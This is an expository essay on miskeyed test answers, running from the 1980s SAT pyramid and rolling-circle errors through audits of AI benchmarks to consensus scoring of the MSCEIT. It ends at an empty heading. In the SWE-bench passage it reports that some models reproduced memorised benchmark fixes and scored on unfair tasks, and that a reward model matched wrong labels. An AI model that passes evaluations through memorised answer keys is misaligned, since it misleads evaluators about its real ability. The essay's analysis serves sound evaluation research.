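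A reader can check this without trigonometry by picturing two copies of the square pyramid side by side on a table, with their bases sharing an edge and every edge one unit long. Each tip is above the centre of its base, so the two tips are one unit apart. The gap between the pyramids has four corners: the two tips and the two ends of the shared edge. Each corner is one unit from the other three, so the gap has the same shape as ABCD.

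ABCD fits into the gap between the two square pyramids. The pyramids' front faces rise from the same straight line at the same slope, so they lie in one plane. The front face of ABCD has its corners at the two tips and the front end of the shared edge, which are all in that plane, so it is flush with the faces on either side. The same is true at the back. Removing one square pyramid leaves Lowen's solid, which has a front, a back, a square base and a triangle at each end.

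(For readers who prefer angles, neighbouring triangles meet at about 70.5° in the small pyramid and 109.5° in the large one, and the exact angles add up to 180°.)

ETS accepted Lowen's answer and raised about 240,000 scores by an average of one point. Lawrence Denenberg, a graduate student in applied mathematics, then argued for eight, which was also among the options. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* explains that he placed one pyramid inside the other rather than against it. The small pyramid's tip would stick out through the square base. James Braswell of ETS called the result a strange-looking object but conceded that the answer was correct. ETS refused to revise the scores again, and Braswell explained that the mathematics section was "not intended for math professors or graduate students".

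That was a practical decision, since the first revision had cost $110,000. It was also reasonable to expect students to treat the pyramids as solid. But if a publisher admits an answer is right and withholds credit because only people with unusual training would give it, those people's scores no longer measure correctness.

An error in the answer key changes one person's score only slightly. If one of fifty official answers is wrong, someone who always finds the true answer scores 49, while someone who shares the test author's mistake can score 50. One point is small compared with the random variation in average students' scores, but at the top of the scale it can decide who ranks first.

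### A wheel that turns four times

On the SAT of 1 May 1982, students had to work out how many revolutions a circle A makes as it rolls around a circle B, with three times its radius, until A's centre returns to its starting point. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) lists the options as 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9. ETS marked 3 as correct because B's circumference is three times A's. Three students in New York State separately showed that the answer is 4.

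At every instant, a wheel that rolls without slipping pivots about the point where it touches the surface. Its centre therefore moves a distance equal to the wheel's radius times the angle turned, on a curved path as well as on a straight one. If A has radius 1 and B has radius 3, the centre of A travels around a circle of radius 4. Hence

$$\text{turns} = \frac{2\pi \times 4}{2\pi \times 1} = 4$$

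The same calculation gives 2 turns for two equal coins, which anyone can check on a table. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* explains the extra turn by imagining a coin that rolls around a poppy seed. The seed's rim has almost no length, but the coin still has to turn once to get around it. Rolling around a square also adds one turn, because the coin pivots 90° at each of the four corners.

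The keyed answer of 3 can be defended to some extent. The point on A that touches B at the start comes back into contact with B three times during the trip, so an observer who turned with the line between the two centres would count three revolutions. In *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) examined the answers of more than 100,000 test-takers and ran two small studies with a physical model. They concluded that the question could count as ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference, but that almost no one noticed. Most of those who chose 3 had presumably just divided one circumference by the other.

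A student who worked out the correct answer, 4, had to leave the question blank or guess which wrong answer the author had thought was right. The College Board rescored 300,000 tests without the question, which removed the penalty but gave no credit to students who had found the right answer.

### Why 830,000 answers held no clue

In *Pyramid Power* (1981), the ETS statistician Howard Wainer examined whether the data could have revealed the error in the pyramid question's key. He had the answers of almost 830,000 students and knew what was wrong with the key, but he found that even a detailed analysis of a sample that large would not have given a clue to the mistake.

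If high scorers had tended to choose the correct answer, five, over the keyed answer, seven, the question would have discriminated poorly between strong and weak students, a problem item analysts look for. Strong students must therefore have chosen seven more often than weak students did, as they would if the key were correct, while five looked like an ordinary wrong option.

The numbers in the following table are invented, but they show how that can happen. They divide the students into fifths by total score.

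| Fifth of students | Chose seven | Chose five | Other or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| Second | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Middle | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Fourth | 56% | 27% | 17% |
| Highest | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Here 29% of all students choose five, which would match the real case if the 240,000 students whose scores rose were the ones who had answered five. Most of them probably did not see that the faces merge. They could have guessed or counted only the square pyramid's faces.

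Suppose that 830 of the 166,000 students in the highest fifth did see it. They would account for half a percentage point of the 22%. The share choosing five would still fall as scores rose, and a larger sample would only measure that misleading pattern more precisely. If ETS had keyed five from the start, students who gave the correct answer would have had lower scores on the rest of the test, and an analyst who trusted these statistics would have changed the key to a wrong answer.

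Item analysis works well when a clerk enters the wrong letter in the answer key, because able students then disagree with the key. *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, a study of computer tests that adapt to the test-taker, lists a low share of right answers as another warning sign, but says that no single statistic is completely reliable.

*Unfair items detection in educational measurement* (2012) explicitly assumes that students at the very top of the scale answer every fair question correctly. It calls a question fair if it is clear, correctly keyed and within the announced syllabus. The proportion of top students who give the keyed answer, p(1), should therefore be 1, and a lower value marks the question as unfair. This method can expose a misprint, but not a mistake that the top students share with the question's author, because p(1) will then be close to 1.

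ETS measured difficulty by converting the proportion of right answers into a number called delta, which is 13 when half the students answer correctly and 15 when about 31% do. Owen observed that a question can have a high delta because it is hard or because it is ambiguous. A reviewer of the phoenix question, whose delta was 13.2, wrote that she would be more inclined to defend it if its delta were 15. Owen took this as proof of muddled thinking, because she seemed to find a question less objectionable when fewer people got it right. She may only have meant, sensibly, that obscure knowledge belongs in hard questions. But she could not have learned from delta whether students missed the question because they lacked the knowledge or because they had noticed the flaw.

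In 2012, Pearson relied on item statistics to defend two reading questions in New York State's eighth-grade exam. In the story, a pineapple challenges a hare to a race. The other animals suspect a trick and cheer for the pineapple, but it never moves, and they eat it. The moral is that pineapples don't have sleeves. Students had to say why the animals probably ate the pineapple and which animal spoke the wisest words. Pearson's official answers were "annoyed" and the owl, who had said that pineapples don't have sleeves.

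The statistician Andrew Gelman thought neither question had a correct answer. Hunger is an obvious reason to eat a pineapple, and the owl had taken a figure of speech literally. Pearson's memo argued from the text and cited a trial in which students who did well on other questions tended to choose the keyed answers. One reader replied to Gelman that good statistics were enough. Such statistics may predict who will do well on similar exams, but they do not show why the animals ate the pineapple, since good students may just be better at recognizing what an examiner wants. The state removed the questions from the scoring.

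### How the errors came to light

ETS had already used the pyramid question in a 1979 SAT, and nobody had publicly challenged it. That year New York State passed a law that required publishers of college admissions tests to let test-takers obtain the scored questions, their own answers and the official answers. Math Lair calls this "truth in testing" law a direct cause of the discovery of the pyramid and integer-row errors, which became public within a week of each other in March 1981.

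Galligan lived in New York, but Lowen was in Florida, where the law did not apply. ETS had meanwhile begun to let high-school students elsewhere see their results. *Testing the Testers*, a 1980 article, describes this as an attempt to persuade other states not to pass similar laws. New York's law probably helped Lowen too, but indirectly.

By June 1982, Education Week was calling the rolling-circle question the fourth error discovered in the SAT within two years. More errors were probably being found because more people could now look at the questions, including students who cared about a single point and had months to think, and not because ETS had suddenly become careless. A person who sees a flaw during the exam has about a minute to decide and can't report it to anyone.

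Access still depended on local rules two decades later. The New York Times reported in 2003 that a Massachusetts student had found an error in a state exam only because of her state's practice. It quoted Kathleen Rhoades, co-author of a report on testing errors, on how hard it was to monitor the companies: "They don't have to let you in".

### Why nobody knows how common such errors are

The published cases show that wrong answer keys can get through expert review, trials and statistical analysis of very large samples. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because an error becomes a published case only if someone sees the question, finds the fault, persists and convinces the publisher. Keegan's correspondence with ETS ran to six letters. Even known cases get overlooked. Li describes the 2003 rescoring as the first of its kind for an ETS test since 1980, but there were others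 in 1982 and 1996.

Rhoades reported that the number of identified human errors in test results had risen sharply. Because of such errors, a competent student may be refused graduation or a qualified teacher a certificate (Galley, 2003). But the number of reported errors rises when states give more tests or more people check them, even if each test is as good as before. The count also includes faults in scoring and reporting, not just wrong answer keys.

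Reviews that start from all the questions avoid some of this selection. Ravitch (2013), in *Atlanta Journal Constitution Testing Errors Widespread*, describes how the reporter Heather Vogell examined statistical reports on more than 92,000 questions given to students in 42 states and Washington, D.C. Such reports can flag questions with unusual response patterns. Some of those questions will be sound but very hard, and a flawed question like the pyramid item would not be flagged.

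Solving every question afresh is a better check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models handle statistics, compared the models' answers with the keys of three exams and rechecked by hand each question where at most one model matched the key. Two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam had wrong keys, one of which swapped simple random and stratified sampling. The other two exams had 48 multiple-choice questions in total and no confirmed errors. These numbers are too small to estimate a general error rate, and the check would miss any question where two or more models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

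There is even less evidence about IQ tests. Publishers keep the questions confidential so that they can use them for many years, and New York's law applied to admissions tests. Psychologists who give IQ tests see the answer keys and can object to a wrong answer, but they could also miss one. The people who wrote and reviewed the pyramid question had the key and no time limit, and they still counted seven faces.

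## Audits of answer keys in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks are published with their answers, so anyone can check them for mistakes without a state law requiring disclosure. Since 2025, several groups have estimated error rates in benchmarks. These rates are far higher than in the three statistics exams, where two of 73 questions had wrong keys.

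### The score of a perfect solver

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's questions are miskeyed, meaning that the official answer is wrong. A system that solves every question correctly loses all of those points and scores 1 − e. With 10% miskeyed, it gets 90%. For other systems, let a be the share of sound questions that a system answers correctly, and w the share of miskeyed questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is

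$$S = (1 - e)\,a + e\,w$$

If 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%, because it answers every sound question correctly (a = 1) and never matches a wrong key (w = 0). A system that answers 96% of the sound questions correctly (a = 0.96) and matches 70% of the wrong keys (w = 0.7) scores higher, at 0.864 + 0.07, or about 93%.

A score above 1 − e therefore needs an explanation. To reach 95% on this benchmark, a system must reproduce at least half of the key's wrong answers. It may have memorised them, if the benchmark was in its training data. It may make the same mistakes as the question writers, as most students presumably did with the rolling circle. It may also gain a little by guessing the key's answer on multiple-choice questions that leave out the right one. Alternatively, the auditors may have overestimated e.

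Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied reward models, which are programs that rate other programs' answers during training. On questions where the analysis had detected a wrong label, one leading reward model agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. One would expect this gap if the benchmark had leaked into the model's training, or if its developers had tuned it too closely to that benchmark.

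Earlier audits mostly put the error rate e below 10%. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. On the examples whose labels they corrected, larger models that had led under the old labels often did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error. At that rate, a solver who answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. Leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, so errors in the key may account for many of the points they still lose.

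### How a filter for difficulty collects errors

Because models did so well on MMLU, benchmark makers began to throw out any question that current models could answer. This filter can keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them miskeyed, and that models solve 70% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 665 sound questions and leaves 285. All 50 miskeyed questions survive, since the models' answers don't match the key, and they now make up 50 of 335, or about 15%. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, only 95 of those are left and the miskeyed share is about 34%. With m for the share miskeyed at submission and s for the share of sound questions that models solve, the share afterwards is

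$$\frac{m}{m + (1 - m)(1 - s)}$$

| Sound questions that models solve | Miskeyed share after filtering, from 5% before |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

The calculation assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the key. When they do, the filter discards the question as too easy. If models that solve 90% of the sound questions also matched the wrong key on 40% of the miskeyed ones, the final share of miskeyed questions would be 24% instead of 34%. So the filter removes only the errors that the models share with the question's author.

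Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions in over a hundred subjects, went through such a filter. The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). An exact-answer question had to defeat every model in the trial, while a multiple-choice question could be solved by one of them, in case of a lucky guess. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through to human review. If 3% of the attempts had involved a wrong key and all of those had got through, they would have made up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. (This is only an illustration. Many attempts may have been new versions of the same question, and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000.)

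Contributors also had reasons to keep trying, since the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. A contributor whose own answer was wrong would see every model disagree with it, and could easily take this as proof that the question was hard.

Human review was supposed to catch such mistakes, but the makers did not expect reviewers to verify the full solution. One published sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which few people could check in an afternoon. The automatic grader could not catch the mistakes either, because it was instructed to compare each response with the official answer and not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

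### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and independent experts to check the 321 questions that had no images. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

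If the answer key is wrong on all of the 30%, someone with perfect knowledge of chemistry and biology would score at most 70% on these questions, and perhaps as little as 50% if they also lost every question in the uncertain group.

The makers replied with their own estimates. Before release, they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full, and used the first round to find and fix common faults. Organisers, authors and auditors then discussed each flagged question until they agreed. This process produced an estimate that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, chance alone could move that by about five percentage points either way. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which followed FutureHouse's criticism, found about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to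 flag a question.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for counting wrong answers. The makers have a fair argument for using several reviewers, since one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. But a process that lets the question's author argue back and requires everyone to agree probably lets some wrong answers stand, though a single dissenter may be mistaken.

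The makers' second argument is weaker. They point out that some questions rest on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. This explains why FutureHouse's agent might find no support for a correct answer, but the makers also required answers to be unambiguous and easy to verify. If only the contributor can check an answer, the answer key relies on one expert's judgment for that question.

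### Working programs that fail the tests

In a coding benchmark, the answer key is a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench gives a model a real software project and a description of a bug that the project's developers once fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and passes only if its code passes all of them. This key is veridical in principle, because the code either works or doesn't, but the developers wrote the tests for their own fix, so a different correct fix may fail them.

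In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. It had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated the remaining error rate at 5–10%. It repeats that estimate on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, where it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required details that a correct fix need not have in 35.5% of the tasks, and checked for features that the task description never mentioned in 18.8%.

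One task was to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The original developers had put part of their fix in a function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another task, the developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three even though the task description covered only one.

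The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the other tasks are sound and none of the 82 can be passed fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so under these assumptions a better programmer could gain only 2.7 percentage points.

Some of that 80.9% probably came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points. One of them required a parameter named edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of another task, reproduced the developers' fix down to the line numbers. Solving an unfair task is therefore close to what a high w means in the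 formula.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents that could run the code then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

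The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, which is more than the 70% that would be left if 30% are broken. Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too lax. The engineers saw this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, which a model can pass with an incomplete repair. A model that passed all of these and all 482 tasks that the engineers did not consider broken would have 551 passes. At least 36 more must therefore have come from tasks that the engineers considered unfair for other reasons. The agents' count puts this number at 26. The model may have remembered the repairs or guessed what the tests wanted, or the reviewers may have been too strict about what a programmer can reasonably infer.

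### Errors that models found

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. Mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and most have never been published.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's notice *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a later AI-assisted review of the whole set had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now check them thoroughly. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total.

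If all of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original benchmark. The real limit was probably higher, because some corrections may have changed a problem's wording without changing its answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models changed little.

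If models solve many of the problems and rarely reproduce a wrong key, errors in the key lower their scores by a similar proportion, so correcting the errors raises every score without changing the ranking. The ranking changes when some models match wrong keys more often than others, as Northcutt's larger models did. Corrections can also reorder closely matched systems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which repairing the questions and reference answers changed which methods ranked highest. A faulty key may therefore be good enough for picking the better of two models, but measuring how much mathematics AI systems still can't do requires a correct one.

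### When a strong model and the key disagree

Auditors can also use the arithmetic of the difficulty filter to choose which questions to check. If 5% of questions are miskeyed and a model solves 90% of the correctly keyed ones, about 34% of its disagreements with the key are caused by errors in the key. For a model that solves 99%, the figure is 84%. Stronger models are therefore better at locating errors, even when nobody trusts them to decide which answer is correct.

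Land's method uses this by looking for labels that don't fit the overall pattern of many models' answers. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. The same kind of statistics did not reveal the error in the pyramid question. They probably work better here because many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules or were copied from older datasets, and able models don't share such errors.

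To decide a case, an auditor needs a reason that others can check. This is easiest in code. If a test requires a function name that the description never gives, any programmer can confirm the problem in a minute once somebody points it out. Mathematics is often nearly as easy, since a calculation or a counterexample may settle a matter that took days to notice. In biology, the auditor may have to weigh one paper against another. It also helps if the auditor solves the question before seeing either answer, as the students who checked Humanity's Last Exam were asked to solve theirs in full. The SWE-bench Pro engineers could see the reference repair from the start, although they formed a judgment before reading the AI analysis.

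Auditors should leave some disagreements unresolved. HLE-Verified, a later revision of Humanity's Last Exam, separates verified and revised questions from uncertain ones. This is more honest than marking every doubtful question "right" or "wrong", and it lets evaluators report a score as a range.

A key that records people's preferences is much harder to overrule. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a collection of paired AI responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the test labels to be wrong. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Other models disagreed with the human label in 73–83% of the cases that the judges had called errors.

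The study concludes that the benchmark penalises models for giving the better answer. This may well be true when the human marker was careless. But AI systems learn from similar text and are trained in similar ways, so the judgments of three models from three companies are not independent. If their shared verdict becomes the key, the benchmark will still measure agreement with a consensus, but one among models instead of people.

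Automatic audits can also overstate the certainty of their findings. BenchGuard, the tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), uses a language model to compare a benchmark's instructions, reference solution and scoring code. It labels a fault "Confirmed" when the model's own confidence is 0.8 or more. According to the paper, these labels are not calibrated probabilities, and an expert still has to decide. Repeating a check does not help if the check has the same flaw as the key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, which audits tasks where a model must apply written rules, found errors shared by the program that produced the reference answers and the one that replayed them, so the two agreed perfectly even though both were wrong.

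An audit that reviews only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key will miss those where both make the same mistake. A good audit therefore leaves fewer errors, but a larger share of them are of this kind. These errors don't lower the scores of the models used in the audit, but they would lower the score of a later system that answered those questions correctly.

### Correcting only the questions that models fail

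Auditors naturally begin with the questions a strong model was marked wrong on, since these include most of the answer-key errors that lower its score. If they check only these questions, corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model scores 80 on a test of 100 questions. Of the 20 answers marked wrong, 8 are actually correct, and the key is wrong. Of the 80 marked correct, 5 are wrong but match errors in the key. Auditing only the answers marked wrong would raise the score to 88, but auditing all 100 would give 83.

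The comparison with other models is distorted even more. Suppose two models are equally good, and ten questions are miskeyed. On the first five, model A gives the true answer and model B gives the wrong answer in the key. On the other five, B gives the true answer and A gives the one in the key. Each gets five points. If auditors then check only the questions on which A was marked wrong, they correct just the first five. A now has ten points and B has none, although each answered five of the ten correctly.

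OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with the tasks that o3 had failed. This was a sensible way to find out why progress had stalled, but it could not show how many of the other 362 tasks had tests that a faulty repair could pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this problem in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed repairs that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject working code because it is badly written, so not every rejection means that a test was too lax. Still, passing the benchmark's tests is weaker evidence of a good repair than it appears.

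The SWE-bench Pro audit was better balanced because it also looked for lax tests. The engineers and the AI agents differed most on this fault. The engineers named it as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. But both looked closely only at the 286 tasks that the first filter had flagged. Checking a random sample of the other 445 would show how much the filter had missed.

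## Studies of tests scored by consensus

Auditors can correct a benchmark because most of its questions have answers that someone can prove, look up or run as code. Makers of tests of emotional skill could not check their answer keys in these ways, so several set the keys by vote. The most widely studied of these tests is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Its developers first defended consensus keys and then gave them up.

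### The test and its two keys

Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, describes the four branches of the MSCEIT, each measured by two sets of questions. In the perceiving branch, people rate the emotions expressed by faces and pictures. In the using branch, they judge which moods help with which tasks and compare feelings with sensations such as heat or colour. The understanding branch covers how emotions blend and change, and the managing branch covers how to handle one's own feelings and other people's.

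A typical question shows a photograph of a face and asks how much happiness it expresses, on a five-point scale from none to extreme. The test uses proportion scoring, so each answer earns the proportion of the sample that chose it. In Wilhelm's example, 40% of the sample choose the middle rating and 20% choose each of the ratings next to it. Someone who sees slightly too much happiness therefore earns the same 0.20 as someone who sees slightly too little, and the score does not show which way a person errs.

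The general key uses the answers of the norming sample. The expert key uses the answers of 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion, scored in the same way.

In *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), Mayer, Salovey and colleagues explained why they trusted the general key. They started from Darwin's view that emotional expression evolved, which implies that people largely share the ability to read it. They also argued that emotions carry information about relationships, such as anger when something blocks a goal or fear at a threat, and that people have come to agree on many of these meanings. On this account, experts on emotion gain their expertise partly by studying how people in general respond, so experts and the public should give similar answers, though the public's would be "messier".

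Mayer and his co-authors added that ordinary IQ tests also rely on agreement. The team behind the third edition of the Wechsler adult test sorted open answers into groups and decided how many points each group deserved. The comparison is only partly fair, because the team judged how accurate each answer was and did not count how many people had given it.

Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews suggested that a test scored by consensus might measure conformity, and that an artist with a new way of expressing a feeling might deserve a higher score than the crowd. Mayer and colleagues replied that a person can find the answer others converge on without having a conventional mind. They wrote that a composer rarely shows creativity by playing consistently off key. This is a good answer to the example of the artist, who has to know what listeners will feel. But Mayer and colleagues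 assumed that people's answers converge on the right one, which was the point in dispute.

### What a correlation of .98 can show

The critics' strongest evidence came from an earlier test by the same authors, two of whom had served as its experts. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews found that scores under the expert and general keys correlated at only .26 overall and .02 on the perceiving branch. On the MSCEIT, which used 21 experts, the correlation rose to .98 among more than 2,000 people.

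Such a high correlation means that it hardly matters which of the two keys a tester uses. It doesn't show that either key is right, because two groups can share an error. Mayer and colleagues themselves note that experts in ancient Greece also thought heavier objects fall faster. A physics test from that period would have had two keys that agreed closely, and a student who gave Galileo's answer would have lost the point under both.

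They also give an example from their own field, a question asking why Billy beat up Bobby. Most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy with himself, as early theories of bullying held. Research from the 1990s suggested that bullies tend to have high self-esteem, in which case the better answer is that he felt very good about himself. The older answer would score higher under a general key for as long as the public believed the older theory, and under an expert key until the experts changed their minds.

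There is some evidence that the experts drew on their own knowledge and did not just repeat common opinion. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared them with 2,112 members of the norming sample. The two groups endorsed many of the same answers, but the experts agreed more closely among themselves, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for emotion in faces. However, the experts might also have agreed more closely because they had read the same textbooks.

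A high correlation between total scores can also hide disagreement on single questions. In *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, Marina Fiori and colleagues compared scores under the public and expert keys, using the answers of 729 French-speaking Belgians. The two scores correlated above .90 on 97 of the 141 questions. On 12 questions the correlation was negative or close to zero, so the public and the experts preferred different answers. Yet the totals for each branch correlated at .94 or more.

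Fiori and her colleagues suspected that the makers had increased the agreement between the two keys by changing the test, perhaps making it worse. This is a guess, and part of the increase probably came from using 21 experts instead of two. But the concern is reasonable, because the keys would disagree on a question that only specialists can answer. They cite the psychometrician Andrew Maul's example of fake smiles, which he found only a restricted group of emotion experts could reliably spot. If the public mistakes a fake smile for a real one, people who spot the fake lose points under the general key. Mayer and his co-authors had thought in 2001 that the general consensus could probably tell real smiles from fake ones as well.

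### Scoring tests whose answers are known

Barchard and her colleagues checked consensus scoring directly by applying one form of it, proportion scoring, to tests with known correct answers and comparing the results with the true scores. The correlation was .999 for easy questions, .796 for moderate ones and .235 for difficult ones. At .235, the two sets of scores share less than 6% of their variation.

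The reason for the fall is easiest to see in questions with two options. Let p_j be the share of the sample that answers question j correctly, and let x_j be 1 if a given person is right and 0 if not. A right answer earns p_j and a wrong one earns 1 − p_j, so the person's total is

$$S = \sum_j \left[(1 - p_j) + (2p_j - 1)\,x_j\right]$$

The first term is the same for everyone. The second shows how much a person gains by being right, which is 2p_j − 1.

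| Share of the sample that is right | Gain from being right |
|---|---|
| 95% | +0.90 |
| 80% | +0.60 |
| 60% | +0.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.40 |

On an easy test, all the gains are positive and fairly similar, so proportion scoring ranks people almost as the true key does. On a difficult test, knowing the right answer raises a person's score on some questions and lowers it on others. A question that divides the sample evenly has no effect on the ranking, although it may separate abler people from less able ones very well. With more than two options, the gain also depends on how the wrong answers are spread across the options.

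So a consensus key is most trustworthy where almost everybody knows the answer, and those questions are of little use for finding anyone exceptional.

Other ways of counting votes do not remove this difficulty. In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) scored the faces and abstract designs of the MSCEIT by five methods in a sample of 102 people: proportion scoring, mode scoring, a lenient form of mode scoring, and two versions based on distance from the group's answer. Proportion and mode scoring looked most promising on reliability, validity and how well the scores spread people out. But the scores correlated only weakly with vocabulary-type knowledge, visual ability and sociable personality traits. Wilhelm objected that testers cannot choose a method only because it yields the most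 consistent scores, since they also need a reason to think it credits the right answers.

An answer key set by experts is also open to the bias against smaller groups that Barchard and Russell found in mode scoring, because one group may make up most of the expert panel.

Small panels also make scoring keys noisy. Barchard and Russell calculate that for someone who truly agrees with half the population on each of ten questions, a norming sample of 100 will usually give an average score between .47 and .53. The same formula gives .43 to .57 for a panel of 21. The noise matters less for the whole MSCEIT, because errors average out over many more questions.

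### The ablest test-takers

If people agree on most of the MSCEIT's questions, the test should work best among people of low ability. Fiori and her colleagues tested this with item response theory. They gave two points for the rating most experts had chosen, one for either adjacent rating, and none for any other.

*What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* reports that on most of the test's questions, the people most likely to choose the experts' answer were not those with the highest estimated ability. The questions were also too easy to separate average people from able ones, though they did separate people of low ability from one another. The test supplied most of its information about people more than one standard deviation below the mean, or about a sixth of the population on a normal curve. According to the paper, it may therefore suit clinical groups but not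 selecting staff.

On 15 of the 20 questions about faces and 28 of the 30 about pictures, the most common answer was that the emotion in question was "not at all present". A person who often sees no emotion could therefore do well on this branch without much insight, although it is meant to measure how well people perceive emotion.

Fiori's team estimated ability from the same answers, scored by the same expert key, which weakens the finding about the ablest people. Anyone who understood emotions better than the experts would have lost points and counted as less able. The analysis can identify questions that don't fit with the rest of the test, but it can't show whether the experts were right about them.

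Wilhelm reports that when people retook the emotional intelligence test that preceded the MSCEIT, their scores fell on nine of the twelve parts and stayed level on the other three. People usually improve when they retake an ordinary intelligence test. Boredom may explain the decline, but a consensus key also makes it possible to lose credit by thinking harder about a question and reaching a less common answer.

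The scores still have some value. Wilhelm cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which scores on the older test correlated at .33 with general mental ability. Peers also saw people with high scores as less aggressive. These results are evidence that the test measures something, but weaker evidence that its answer key is correct. Someone who reads faces as everybody else does may get on well with others even when the common reading is wrong.

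In 2012 Maul reviewed each step of the argument linking people's answers on the MSCEIT to the ability that is supposed to cause them, and found reasons for concern at every step. He held that different responses should reflect different levels of emotional intelligence, and that researchers had yet to explain what makes one person score higher than another. The test's developers replied in *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), defending the scoring and arguing from a reanalysis of data from 5,000 people that many published reliability figures were too low. But reliability was not Maul's main point, and a consensus key can rank people very consistently by how typical their answers are.

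### Why the authors changed the key

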